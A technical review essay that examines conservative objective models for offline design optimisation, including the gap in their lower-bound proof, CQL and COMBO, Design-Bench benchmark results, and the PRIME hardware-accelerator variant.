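CQL's formula can penalise a good action just because it is rare in the logged data. Suppose the data for some state came from both an expert and a randomly acting agent, and the learned policy picks the expert's action 90 per cent of the time. If that action makes up half the data for that state, its Q-value falls by α(0.9/0.5 − 1) = 0.8α. If it makes up a tenth, its Q-value falls by 8α.

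Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that CQL's low estimates can hide the best actions, especially when the logged data come from mediocre behaviour. They mixed random and expert data for two simulated robots, Walker2d and Halfcheetah, in logs of a million steps each. As the random share rose from 50 to 90 per cent, CQL's performance fell on both. This is only weak evidence of excessive pessimism, because the expert data also shrank from 500,000 steps to 100,000, and an agent with no penalty might have got worse too. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the imbalance in the data.

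One proposed remedy is to group similar samples into clusters and train more often on those from small clusters, with an extra penalty on unfamiliar actions to limit the added risk. The other is to multiply the term that raises Q-values by 1 + δ(s), where δ(s) measures how far the learned policy differs from the log in state s, up to a chosen cap. In the junction example this difference is 1.87. With a cap of 1, all three Q-values rise by 1, to 6.67, 7 and 5, and the policy's average value is too low by 0.87 instead of 1.87. The combined method reportedly outperforms earlier ones on most of the tasks tested.

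The stronger term would not help a designer. It adds the same amount to every action in a state, which matters in reinforcement learning because it changes how states compare with one another. A design problem has only one state, so the term would just add a constant αδ to the surrogate's output. The slopes would not change, and gradient ascent would end at the same designs. Training more often on rare, high-scoring designs could make a difference, because it changes how well the network fits them.

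*COMBO*, by Yu, Kumar and colleagues, addresses another source of excessive caution in CQL, which learns Q-values only at states in the log. It trains a second network to predict the next state and the reward, then lets the current policy act in this simulation, starting from logged states. Training then lowers the Q-values of the simulated state-action pairs and raises those of the logged ones. As in a conservative objective model, the penalty applies to inputs that the learned system itself generated.

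Yu and colleagues also fit Bellman targets on a mixture of logged and simulated data, so a state-action pair that is missing from the log still has a target. Suppose the mixture is half and half, the same policy generates all the simulated data, and each Q-value can be set freely. Then the Q-value of a pair that occurs only in simulation settles at Q = B − 2α instead of falling without limit. They report that COMBO is less conservative than CQL under certain conditions, and that it had the highest score on nine of 12 simulated robot tasks.

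A designer could copy this by training a second surrogate with plain regression and using its predictions as targets at the ascent endpoints. If the network could fit every point freely, its prediction at each endpoint would be 2α below the second surrogate's. But because the reduction is the same at every endpoint, the unmeasured designs would keep the order the second surrogate gave them, including its mistakes.

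## Is the trained model really a lower bound on the true score?

Trabucco and colleagues present the trained surrogate as a lower bound on the true score for the designs that gradient ascent reaches. If that held for each design, an engineer could rely on a high prediction, because the real design would score at least that well. Their formal result is weaker because it covers only an average over many designs, and its proof has a gap. Under fairly mild conditions, the penalty does make predictions at ascent endpoints lower than regression alone would. But whether those predictions are lower than the true scores depends on quantities that nobody can measure offline.

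### What Proposition 1 claims

Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper compares two averages over the ascent endpoints, with one climb from each design in the dataset:

mean[f̂(x(T))] ≤ mean[f(x(T))]

The left side is the surrogate's average prediction and the right side is the average true score. The claim applies after a long training run if α is "sufficiently large". It also rests on several assumptions, most of which do not match the experiments.

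| Assumption | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| The true score changes by at most L per unit of distance between designs (it is L-Lipschitz) | L is unknown, and some true scores drop sharply |
| The surrogate is L̂-Lipschitz, with L̂ sufficiently larger than L | nothing enforces this |
| Small weight updates change predictions linearly | two hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent |
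| Random noise gives every input some chance of being an endpoint | the climbs have no noise |
| A narrow bell curve around each data point replaces the point itself | training uses the points themselves |
| The neural tangent kernel is positive semi-definite | always true |
| α is sufficiently large | the gap limit sets α, which can fall to 0 |

The neural tangent kernel describes how training at one input affects the prediction at another. For inputs x and x′ it is

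G(x, x′) = ∇θf̂(x) · ∇θf̂(x′)

where ∇θ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. In the one-weight surrogate f̂(x) = wx, the kernel is G(x, x′) = x·x′. A weight update that raises the prediction at x′ = 2 therefore also raises it at 3 and lowers it at −1. In the limit of an infinitely wide network, theorists can treat the predictions as linear in the weights during training, and the kernel then determines how every prediction changes.

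### How the proof works

Trabucco and colleagues differentiate the loss with the endpoints fixed, and use the linear approximation to find how one weight update changes the prediction at any input x:

f̂(x) after the update = f̃(x) − λα · (mean G(x, endpoints) − mean G(x, data))

Here f̃(x) is the prediction that the same update would give without the penalty, and λ is the learning rate for the weights. The penalty lowers the prediction at x if the kernel ties x more closely to the endpoints than to the data. The formal statement also includes a floor, because the surrogate changes by at most L̂ per unit of distance, so its prediction at x can't be lower than its prediction at a data point minus L̂ times the distance between them. The assumption that L̂ is much larger than L keeps this floor low enough that it doesn't interfere with the lower bound.

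The next step averages the change over all the endpoints. The penalty lowers their average prediction by

Δ = λα · (mean G(endpoint, endpoint′) − mean G(data, endpoint))

and the proof needs Δ to be at least 0 at every update. For this, Trabucco and colleagues cite a theorem about conservative Q-learning (CQL), on the grounds that the kernel is positive semi-definite. They conclude that after many updates the average prediction at the endpoints is below the average true score.

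### Does the key inequality hold?

A kernel is positive semi-definite if, for any positive or negative weights c on the inputs, the sum of cᵢcⱼG(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is at least 0. Every tangent kernel has this property because the sum is the squared length of the vector Σ cᵢ∇θf̂(xᵢ). But the property only guarantees the sign of the sum when the same weights appear on both sides of the kernel. In Δ, one side has the endpoint weights and the other has the endpoint weights minus the data weights.

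Two designs, A and B, are enough for a counterexample. Suppose that all the data are at A, that 60 per cent of the endpoints are at A and 40 per cent at B, and that the kernel is the identity, so training at one design doesn't affect the other. Apart from the factor λα, the first term of Δ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and the second is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.60, so Δ is −0.08. The penalty has raised the average prediction at the endpoints, because the update raises the prediction at A by 0.4 and lowers the one at B by the same amount, and more of the endpoints are at A.

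The CQL theorem avoids this by dividing by the density of the data. When each action's value can be set freely and the policy π also supplies the penalised actions, the policy's average value falls by α times

Σ (π − π_β)²/π_β

where π_β is the share of each action in the log. Zhang and colleagues identify this sum as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. It can't be negative. To apply it to the two designs, B needs some data, so let the data weights be 0.9 and 0.1. Without the division, the quantity is 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.9) + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.1) = −0.06. With it, the quantity is 0.6 × (0.6/0.9 − 1) + 0.4 × (0.4/0.1 − 1) = 1.

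The division appears when training reaches the minimum of the loss, because a design with little data has only a weak regression term to hold its prediction up. It does not appear in a single gradient step. Kumar and colleagues prove their inequality for a linear model trained to the minimum, then extend it to neural networks by analysing one gradient step with the tangent kernel. They state that a similar analysis shows the penalty term to be non-negative, but the −0.06 in the example is a counterexample to that claim too. So the theory that the 2021 proof builds on already had the same gap.

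Even the linear theorem needs an unstated condition. Suppose a one-weight model assigns values w and 2w to two equally common actions, and the policy always picks the first. The penalty is α(w − 1.5w) = −0.5αw. Training can lower the penalty by raising w, which also raises the value of the action the policy picks. The theorem holds if the model can add a constant to all its values.

### What survives

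In the two-design example, the first update raises the average prediction over the endpoints, but later updates lower it. The regression term keeps A's prediction at most 0.4α above its measured score, while nothing stops B's prediction from falling. With a learning rate of 0.01, the average drops below the plain surrogate's after about 90 updates.

A more general argument doesn't need a kernel. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the penalty, so at the minimum of the loss, a network with an output bias still has an average prediction on the data equal to the average measured score. The penalty also can't widen the gap between the average predictions at the endpoints and on the data, because a network with a wider gap than the plain surrogate's would have a higher penalty and no better fit. The average prediction at the endpoints is therefore no higher than the plain surrogate's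 at the same inputs.

This argument assumes that the endpoints stay fixed and that training converges, but training wouldn't converge if all the predictions could vary independently. For a real network that has nearly stopped changing, the penalty still makes the predictions at the endpoints lower than they would be without it.

### Lower than the plain surrogate or lower than the truth?

Suppose the true scores at some endpoints average −2, in units where the dataset's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plain surrogate might predict 6 there and a conservative one 0.5. The penalty has removed most of the error, but the conservative surrogate still overestimates by 2.5.

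Kumar and colleagues address this problem for CQL. They show that their penalised values are below those of an ordinary least-squares fit, but note that the fit itself can overestimate. They therefore require α to be at least the plain fit's average overestimate divided by the reduction that each unit of α brings. If the plain fit overestimates by 8 on average and each unit of α lowers the average by 2, α must be at least 4. Trabucco and colleagues omit this step and go directly from a comparison with an unpenalised update to a bound on the true score, so their "sufficiently large" α must also be large enough to offset any overestimate by the unpenalised model.

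Nobody can calculate this threshold for a design problem, since the overestimate at the endpoints depends on true scores that the method can't query. Kumar and colleagues note that any α above 0 is enough if the linear model can represent the true values exactly, but they also assume that the data determine every weight. The Ant network has more than 400 weights for every training design, so the data can't determine them all, and training may not find the true score even if the network can represent it.

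The published method sets α from the gap instead. If the climbs raise the prediction by only 0.4 on average, α falls to 0, even if the same climbs lower the true score by 2. In the 2020 workshop version, Trabucco and colleagues warned that the learned function might not be a lower bound at the inputs of interest if the penalised inputs were badly chosen, and might not be robust if α was too small.

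### Why a larger α may not be enough

The threshold from CQL assumes the endpoints stay fixed as α grows. In a conservative objective model they move, because each climb follows the current surrogate. A climb with small enough steps always ends at a higher prediction than it started from, so the average prediction at the current endpoints is at least the average prediction on the data. The output bias keeps the average prediction on the data equal to the average measured score. If the climbs lead to designs that are truly worse than the data on average, the surrogate therefore overestimates them on average, however large α is.

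Raising α still helps. It can push predictions far below the truth where earlier climbs ended, and later climbs then stop going there. The climbs also get shorter, so they reach designs whose true scores are closer to those of the starting designs. The overestimate shrinks towards 0, but if the climbs make designs worse, it doesn't become an underestimate. The noise that Proposition 1 assumes could change this, since a random jump can land on a lower prediction. A step size that is too large could also change it, but the published climbs have no noise and use a step size meant to prevent overshooting.

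Once training has settled, predictions and true scores have the same average where the climbs start, so the bound in Proposition 1 holds when the climbs raise the true score, on average, by at least as much as the surrogate predicts. It holds in the one-weight example under the gap limit, where the climbs raise the true score by an average of 1.12 and the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.5. It fails in the example with true scores of −2, where the true score falls by 2 and the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.5.

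For discrete tasks the gap limit is 2.0, so the model could overestimate the score by 4 for the same drop in the true score. The workshop version's limit of 0.05, in the same units, would reduce the error in the first case from 2.5 to 2.05. A tighter limit reduces the predicted gain, but most of this error comes from the drop in the true score.

### What a very large α costs

In the one-weight example, a larger α makes the surrogate underestimate the endpoints by more, relative to how far the climbs move. But at α = 10 the bound is of little use, because the slope is 0.04 instead of the correct 1 and the surrogate predicts 0.08 for a known design whose true score is 2.

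Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, explain what a heavily penalised network learns instead. An energy-based model is a network that gives each input a number from which one can calculate the input's probability. Contrastive divergence trains such a network by starting from real data, moving the inputs a few steps towards higher probability, then lowering the network's output at the new inputs and raising it at the data. The conservative penalty does almost exactly the same, but without the random noise that contrastive divergence adds to the steps. Beckham and Pal conclude that α sets how the network divides its capacity between predicting scores and modelling which designs are likely to occur. With α = 0 it only predicts scores, and with an extremely large α it models the distribution of designs well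 but predicts their scores badly.

They illustrate this with points on a two-dimensional spiral. The score is highest at the centre, but the centre isn't on the spiral, so the best valid designs are the points of the spiral closest to it. They trained the model with α = 0 and with α = 50, which strongly favours modelling the data. Using a variant with noisy climbs, they found it difficult to choose an α that gave samples both close to the centre and on the spiral. They attribute this to using one network for both jobs. This is a toy problem with a small network, but it shows why "sufficiently large" doesn't mean that α can be raised freely.

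### The average and the design that is built

Even where Proposition 1 holds, the surrogate can make large errors on individual designs. If it underestimates 99 endpoints by 0.1 each and overestimates one by 9, the average error is −0.009 and the bound holds. Trabucco and colleagues write in their introduction that the models "never overestimate" at unfamiliar inputs close to the data, which is a stronger claim than the proposition.

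*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that CQL has the same limitation, since its bound covers the policy's average value and not the value of every action. Kumar and colleagues chose this deliberately because bounding every action would make the estimates more pessimistic. An average suits reinforcement learning, where the agent's return is an average over the actions its policy takes. But an engineer builds particular designs, which come from gradient ascent started at the best data points.

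Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge the difference, writing that the bound holds for the returned design in expectation, with an extra offset that depends on L̂ and on the distance between that design and the endpoints of the other climbs. The offset may be large. In normalised units, two randomly chosen Ant designs are about 11 apart. If the surrogate's slope is 0.16, as a steady climb within the gap limit would need, the offset over that distance is about 1.8 standard deviations. L̂ is the steepest slope anywhere, so it would be at least 0.16, and the proof assumes that it is large.

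The lower bound can also fail at the returned design. The search climbs the surrogate's predictions from the best known design, so the final prediction is higher than the one at the start. If the surrogate fits the starting design accurately, it overestimates any returned design that is truly worse than the starting one.

### Near the data and within 50 steps

Trabucco and colleagues intend the bound to hold only within T steps of gradient ascent from the data, which is as far as their search goes. This answers the objection that a surrogate can't be a lower bound everywhere, and the gap limit strengthens it more than their proof does.

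An ascent step of size η on a slope g moves the design by ηg and raises the prediction by about ηg², so a climb of T small steps that raises the prediction by r can't be longer than √(ηTr). The published settings for Ant are η = 0.39 and T = 50, so the gap limit of 0.5 keeps the average length of a climb to about 3.1, while the typical distance between designs is 11. For the Hopper controller, the average length is at most about 9.5 and the typical distance is about 101. So the penalty keeps the climbs close to the data on average.

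Staying close limits the overestimate if the true score is smooth. The true score can fall by at most L times the length of the climb, so the average overestimate at the endpoints is at most

τ + L√(ηTτ)

For Ant, if the true score changes by no more than 0.16 per unit of distance, the cap on overestimation is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 standard deviation. A plain surrogate whose climbs raised the prediction by 10 could move the designs by up to 13.9 and overestimate them by up to about 12. Reducing the maximum overestimation from about 12 to 1 is a real benefit, and it requires neither the tangent kernel nor a large α. But the cap still allows the trained model to overestimate by up to 1 standard deviation, so it does not make the model a lower bound on the true score.

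The cap depends on L, and the data may give a poor estimate of L. If valid designs form a thin sheet, the measurements show only how the score changes along the sheet, but a climb of length 3 may leave it. The true score can also jump, as it does in the D'Kitty task, so a design could be well within the region that the penalty covers and still score far below its prediction.

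## Did true scores hold up in the original experiments?

The lower bound is not guaranteed, so the case for the penalty depends on experiments. In 2021, Trabucco and colleagues ran the method on the seven benchmark tasks, with eight trials per task, and used each task's oracle to score the 128 designs from every trial. True scores held up far better than under plain gradient ascent on the three simulated-robot tasks, but plain gradient ascent did better on two other tasks.

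The 2021 paper compares the method with nine baselines. Six are plain gradient ascent, gradient ascent on the lowest prediction of an ensemble, gradient ascent on the ensemble's mean prediction, CbAS, autofocused CbAS, and model inversion networks. The other three are general-purpose optimisers. REINFORCE trains a probability distribution over designs and shifts it towards high-scoring ones. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that samples designs around a centre, then moves the centre and reshapes the spread. Bayesian optimisation fits a model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and picks the designs with the highest expected improvement. Trabucco and colleagues took the baselines' results from their benchmark paper, Design-Bench.

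### The penalty against plain gradient ascent

The table gives means over eight trials, on the benchmark's common scale.

| Task | Best training design | Plain ascent, best-of-128 | Conservative, best-of-128 | Plain ascent, median | Conservative, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper controller | 1.0 | 1.035 | 2.056 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
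| GFP | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.838 | 0.864 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.699 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.497 |

On Ant, plain ascent made the robots worse. With the penalty, the median design scored almost four times as high as plain ascent's, and the best design easily beat the training data. The penalty also made results more repeatable on D'Kitty, where the standard deviation of the median across trials was 0.200 for plain ascent and 0.003 for the conservative model.

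Plain ascent took 200 steps and the conservative search took 50, so the two methods differ in more than the penalty. Plain ascent gets worse when it runs too long, so some of its losses may come from the extra 150 steps. Running plain ascent for 50 steps would separate the two effects, but the tables don't include that run. Trabucco and colleagues plot true scores over 50 steps only for Hopper and UTR, so there is no equal-length comparison for the large gain on Ant.

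### The penalty against the other baselines

Trabucco and colleagues report that the conservative model's average best-of-128 score over the seven tasks is 0.985, 16 per cent above the next best method. Much of that lead comes from Hopper, which carries more weight in the average than any other task because its scores can go well above 1. The third column below gives the average without Hopper.

| Method | Average best-of-128, seven tasks | The same without Hopper | Average median, seven tasks |
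|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative model | 0.985 | 0.807 | 0.590 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.852 | 0.730 | 0.528 |
| Ensemble, lowest | 0.829 | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.750 | 0.704 | 0.464 |
| Model inversion networks | 0.745 | 0.799 | 0.574 |
| CbAS | 0.699 | 0.793 | 0.444 |
| Autofocused CbAS | 0.687 | 0.779 | 0.441 |
| CMA-ES | 0.674 | 0.686 | 0.311 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.478 |
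| REINFORCE | 0.541 | 0.635 | 0.395 |

Without Hopper, the conservative model still ranks first, but it leads model inversion networks by only 1 per cent. On Hopper, it scored 2.056 and the ensemble mean scored 1.586, with standard deviations of 0.314 and 0.454. With eight trials each, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a real advantage.

The paper also counts how often each method is "optimal", meaning within one standard deviation of the best result on a task. The conservative model is optimal on four of the seven tasks, the same number as model inversion networks. The count is hard to reproduce for Ant. CMA-ES had the highest mean on that task, 1.214, with a standard deviation of 0.732, so any method above 0.482 should qualify. Bayesian optimisation scored 0.819 on Ant, but the paper lists it with no optimal results.

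The conservative model's strength is that it did not fail badly on any task. Model inversion networks and CbAS failed on Hopper, the gradient-ascent baselines on Ant, and CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation on GFP.

### Did it beat the data on every task?

Trabucco and colleagues write that only their method outperforms the best training design on every task. The best-of-128 scores support this, though on Superconductor the margin is 0.040 with a standard deviation of 0.033.

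The results are weaker for the median design. It beat the best training design on GFP, TF Bind 8 and UTR, and tied with it on D'Kitty, but fell short on Superconductor (0.386 against 0.399), Ant (0.519 against 0.565) and Hopper (0.375 against 1.0). So the claim holds if an engineer can test all 128 designs and keep the best one. A single Hopper controller picked at random from the 128 would probably be much worse than the best controller in the dataset.

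A median score below that of the best training design does not prove that the search made designs worse. The search starts from the 128 best training designs, and their median is also below the best. The tables don't include the scores of these starting designs, so they don't show whether the typical Hopper controller improved or got worse. They also omit the score of the single design that the published algorithm returns.

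The median can also favour a method whose designs hardly change. Bayesian optimisation had a median of 0.567 on Ant, higher than the conservative model's 0.519 and almost exactly the score of the best training design. Its median was the same in all eight trials, probably because many of the proposals stayed close to known designs. The conservative model's best robot out of 128 was much better, scoring 0.944 against 0.819 for Bayesian optimisation.

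For GFP and Superconductor, whether a proposal beats the training data depends partly on how each is scored. The training scores are laboratory measurements, while the proposals are scored by a learned oracle, and Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that the two can disagree. They replaced the UTR training scores with the oracle's predictions because the disagreement was especially bad there, but kept the measured scores for the other two tasks. On GFP, the conservative model's median and best-of-128 scores are both 0.864, and most of the baselines had nearly the same best-of-128 score. If the oracle also gives about 0.864 to proteins already in the training set, a method could appear to beat the data by returning its starting designs unchanged.

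Noise affects the best-of-128 scores on the robot tasks. In the 2020 workshop version, Trabucco and colleagues averaged 16 simulated runs for each Ant or D'Kitty body because the results varied a lot from run to run. The 2021 oracle uses one run of 100 time steps for each body and one run of 1,000 for each Hopper controller. If all 128 designs were equally good and the noise in a single run had a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score would be about 0.26 too high on average. The best training score is also the highest of many noisy scores, so the noise doesn't clearly favour either the new designs or the training data. But a design picked for having the highest score would probably do worse in a second test, whereas the median score is much less sensitive to noise.

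### Where the penalty cost something

On Superconductor, the penalty lowered the median from 0.476 to 0.386 and the best-of-128 score from 0.518 to 0.439. On TF Bind 8, it lowered the median from 0.609 to 0.497 and the best-of-128 score from 0.977 to 0.945.

A cautious method has little to guard against on TF Bind 8. There are only 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight DNA letters, every one is a real molecule with a measured score, and about half are in the training set. The best sequences are missing from the training data, so the surrogate still has to extrapolate to higher scores. But the search can't reach an invalid design, because the code turns every point in the continuous space back into one of those sequences. Keeping the search close to the data therefore mostly limits improvement.

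The oracle may partly explain the Superconductor result. It is a random forest, which predicts by averaging the measured values of training examples grouped with the new input. Even an impossible chemical formula therefore gets an average of real temperatures, so its score can't collapse the way a simulated robot's does when it falls over. If plain ascent proposed materials that no one could make, their scores would hardly drop. The benefit of caution may therefore be larger than this task shows, though the oracle wouldn't explain why the conservative model also trailed CbAS and model inversion networks, which try to stay near real materials.

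In the conference proceedings abstract, Trabucco and colleagues list superconducting materials among the problems on which their method outperforms a number of existing methods. On that problem, the paper's table shows that it beat only two of the nine baselines on the best-of-128 score and five on the median score.

The claim fits the 2020 workshop results better. The workshop version used 16 trials per task, and the scores below are best-of-128 in each task's original units.

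| Task, 2020 version | Best training design | Plain ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFP | 3.152 | 2.894 | 3.305 |
| Drug activity | 6.558 | 6.401 | 6.876 |
| Superconductor | 73.9 | 89.6 | 110.0 |
| Hopper controller | 1,361.6 | 1,050.8 | 2,395.7 |
| Ant | 108.5 | 399.9 | 378.8 |
| D'Kitty | 215.9 | 390.7 | 341.4 |

In 2020, the penalty helped on Superconductor, but plain gradient ascent, which has no penalty, had the highest score of all five methods on both Ant and D'Kitty. In 2021, these results were reversed. Trabucco and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a surrogate without the penalty "performs poorly in all cases", but their table contradicts this for Ant and D'Kitty.

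Both the tasks and the method changed between the versions. The 2020 Superconductor task described each material by 81 summary features, such as the mean atomic mass of its elements, while the 2021 task uses the amounts of 86 elements. The 2020 robot datasets contained small random variations on one default body. For the 2021 datasets, the researchers ran CMA-ES from random starting bodies and kept those it found along the way. On the 2020 Ant task, all five methods more than tripled the best training score, so almost any search succeeded and conservative predictions could help little.

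The gap limit, the length of the search and the rule for picking a design also changed, so the reversal can't be attributed to any single change. But the penalty's benefit clearly depends on how a dataset was collected and how its designs are represented, and knowing that the designs are robots or materials isn't enough to predict it. Hopper is the only task on which the penalty gave a large gain in both versions.

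### True scores during the climb

Trabucco and colleagues tested stability by plotting the true best-of-128 score after each of 50 ascent steps on Hopper and UTR. With plain ascent, the score peaked and soon fell, while with the conservative model it reached a higher level and stayed there. Both methods took the same number of steps, so on Hopper the comparison supports the view that the penalty itself helps.

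For UTR, the plot covers a narrow range, from 8.2 to 8.7 on a scale of ribosome loading, a measure of how actively cells translate the sequence into protein. Any decline in the plot made almost no difference to the best design. Plain ascent had a best-of-128 score of 0.695 after 200 steps, and the conservative model had 0.699 after 50.

The plots follow only the best of 128 designs, so a curve would stay level if one controller remained excellent while the other 127 stopped working. Plain ascent's final scores on Hopper fit this pattern. Plotting the median at each step would test for such a collapse more directly.

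The 2021 test also stops at 50 steps, as far as the training penalty reaches. The workshop version ran 500 steps on Hopper, Superconductor, GFP and drug activity. Trabucco and colleagues report that on all four the conservative model kept a higher true score for longer. But scores varied so much along the path that choosing a step at random would be unreliable. The penalty also only delayed the decline, because designs still left the valid region eventually.

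Another set of plots in the workshop paper suggests how far predictions can drift from true scores. On Hopper, the scale for predicted returns runs to 10,000, while the scale for true returns stops at 3,000. On Superconductor, the scales end at 400 degrees for predictions and 120 for true scores. The plots include several predictors, and it is unclear from the caption whether the network used for the search was trained with the penalty. If it was, the plots would be evidence against the lower bound for long searches.

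A flat curve can mean that the surrogate is guiding the search well, or only that the designs have almost stopped changing, and the plots don't show how much they changed.

### The test of the gap limit

Trabucco and colleagues also repeated the 50-step test on both tasks with five values of τ each. They used 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 for Hopper, and 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 and 8.0 for UTR. They concluded that, within these ranges, a higher τ makes the search more stable, and that the method is robust to the exact choice of τ.

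This is the opposite of what the formula suggests, since a higher τ allows a larger gap. With τ high enough, the method becomes plain gradient ascent, which deteriorates on the same tasks. So if raising τ does improve stability at first, raising it further must eventually make stability worse.

The results of the 2020 workshop test were closer to what the formula predicts. Trabucco and colleagues varied τ between 0 and 0.5 on Superconductor and drug activity, and performance fell when τ was too large. They described the method as robust for values up to 0.1 and chose 0.05. The 2021 value for continuous tasks, 0.5, is ten times as large and is at the top of the range tested in 2020.

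The 2021 paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the conference poster doesn't mention τ. "Stable" in the paper may mean reaching and keeping a high score. On Hopper, the gap limit caps the average length of a climb at about 4 when τ = 0.1 and about 19 when τ = 2.0, while two typical designs are about 101 apart. A search with a very tight limit can't get far enough to find a better controller, so its curve would stay low. A tight limit may also drive α up until the network mostly learns to tell data points from other inputs, and its slopes are no longer a useful guide. Or the plotted runs may have used τ differently from the printed formula, which someone could check against the training script for conservative models in *design baselines*.

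The chosen values of τ, 0.5 for Hopper and 2.0 for UTR, are each the middle of the five tested. This suggests that stability stopped improving at higher values or that other factors mattered. Trabucco and colleagues varied τ on only one continuous and one discrete task, so the 2021 plots don't show whether 0.5 also suits Ant or Superconductor.

### How many designs does one need to test?

The budget of 128 tests is arbitrary, and many laboratories could run only a few. Trabucco and colleagues therefore varied the number of designs tested from 1 to 128, again on Hopper and UTR, and recorded the best true score among them. On Hopper, the conservative model came close to its full score with 55 tests. Plain ascent needed about twice as many to reach its own best score, which was lower. In the conference poster, Trabucco and colleagues give the number as 50 and say the method's performance stays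 nearly constant down to that budget.

They take the nearly flat curve from 55 to 128 tests as evidence that the method consistently produces good designs, but a small number of good designs could produce the same curve. Suppose that five of the 128 designs are excellent and the engineer tests 55 picked at random. The chance of testing at least one of the five is 94 per cent. With three excellent designs it is 82 per cent, and with one it is 43 per cent. So the curve could be nearly flat even if only about 4 per cent of the designs were good. This fits the Hopper results, where the best of 128 designs scored 2.056 and the median was 0.375.

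Plain ascent needed about 110 tests, which by the same reasoning suggests that it usually had only one or two good controllers in each batch. The penalty seems to have produced more. But a random design from the batch is usually poor, so with a budget of one to ten tests, the Hopper results are much less encouraging than the invariance claim suggests. Ranking the designs by predicted score before testing could help, if the surrogate ranks them well.

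### Who could see the true scores?

An engineer working offline has to fix every setting before measuring anything, while the benchmark's researchers could consult the oracle at any time. Trabucco and colleagues chose the ascent step size by a rule that requires only predictions, so an offline engineer could follow it too. But their evidence for τ and the number of search steps is plots of true scores on Hopper and UTR, two of the seven tasks on which they then report results.

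The paper describes the true scores in those plots as an aid to analysis and correctly notes that the algorithm never observed them, but the people who set its parameters did. Between the workshop version and the final one, they raised τ, shortened the search, dropped the extra networks and gave discrete tasks their own settings. The paper doesn't say how much the true scores influenced these changes.

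The researchers had limited scope for tuning because they used one set of values for all four continuous tasks and another for all three discrete ones. If they had chosen settings purely to raise the benchmark average, they would have had reason to fix the weak result on Superconductor, which shares its settings with Hopper. The baselines had a similar advantage, since the same research group ran them with the same access to true scores.

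A rough check is to leave out the two tasks that appear in the plots. On the other five, the conservative model's average best-of-128 score is 0.828, against 0.819 for model inversion networks, 0.813 for CbAS and 0.705 for plain ascent. Its median is higher than plain ascent's on GFP, Ant and D'Kitty and lower on Superconductor and TF Bind 8. It still beats plain ascent on average, but almost all of that advantage comes from Ant, and its lead over the best generative method is too small to mean much with eight trials. A stricter design would choose τ and the number of steps on some tasks and report results only on others, or have the experiments run by groups that had no part in choosing the settings.

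## How has the method been used to design hardware accelerators?

A hardware accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that runs a narrow class of programs quickly, such as the neural networks in a phone's camera. In *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues at Google and Berkeley (2021) adapted conservative objective models to search for better accelerators using records of past simulations. They called their version PRIME.

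### The chips and the records

A PRIME design consists of ten settings: the width and height of the grid of processing elements, the memory in each element, the number of cores, the memory in each core, the number of compute lanes, three further memory sizes (for instructions, network parameters and intermediate results) and the input/output bandwidth. Each setting has between 4 and 11 allowed values, which gives 452,760,000 combinations. A design's score is its latency, the time in milliseconds that the chip takes to run a particular neural network, so lower is better. The chip must also fit within an area limit, which was 29 mm² for chips designed for a single network.

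They used nine networks, which they call applications. Three are versions of MobileNet, which classifies images, and three are Google's own object-detection networks, labelled M4, M5 and M6. Another is U-Net, which marks out regions of an image. The last two are the encoder and decoder of t-RNN, a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time.

Most combinations of settings do not give a working chip. In *Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, a post for a general audience, Yazdanbakhsh and Kumar (2022) attribute the failures to build errors in silicon or to software that cannot compile the application or map it onto the chip. Of about 7 million records in the released data, 22 per cent describe feasible designs, ranging from 30 per cent for M5 down to 10 per cent for U-Net, according to the counts in Google Research's accompanying notebook, *prime_dataset_colab.ipynb*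 (2022).

PRIME trained on at most 8,000 feasible designs per application, and the researchers deliberately chose slow ones, much as Design-Bench withholds the best designs.

### A loss that raises predictions

Because low latency is good, overestimating a design now means predicting a latency that is too low. The penalty therefore has to raise predictions. PRIME minimises

mean[(f̂(x) − y)²] − α · mean[f̂(x⁻)] − β · mean[f̂(x′)]

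Here f̂ is the predicted latency, y the simulated latency and x a feasible design from the records. The designs x⁻ are ones with low predicted latency, found by a search on the current network, and x′ are infeasible designs from the records. Training pushes up the predicted latency of both x⁻ and x′, which are called negative examples.

The infeasible designs have no latency to fit, so ordinary regression would discard more than three quarters of the records. PRIME instead trains the surrogate to predict high latency for them, with a separate weight β on this term. They are safer negative examples than the designs the search finds, which may be excellent. Every infeasible design is known to be useless, so raising its predicted latency is never a mistake in itself, although it may also raise the predictions for similar designs that work.

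PRIME's loss omits the data term of the original loss, so the network can lower the loss by adding a constant to every prediction. For a network that fits the data well, the constant that minimizes the loss is (α + β)/2. The shift doesn't change the ranking of the designs, so it doesn't harm the search.

A larger difficulty is that no measurements limit the predictions for negative examples, and PRIME keeps α and β fixed instead of adjusting them with a gap limit. The linear penalty terms diverged, so Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues clipped the network's predictions to between −10,000 and 10,000. Once a prediction reaches the upper limit, raising it further doesn't change the loss, so the penalty no longer affects that design.

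### Finding negative examples without gradients

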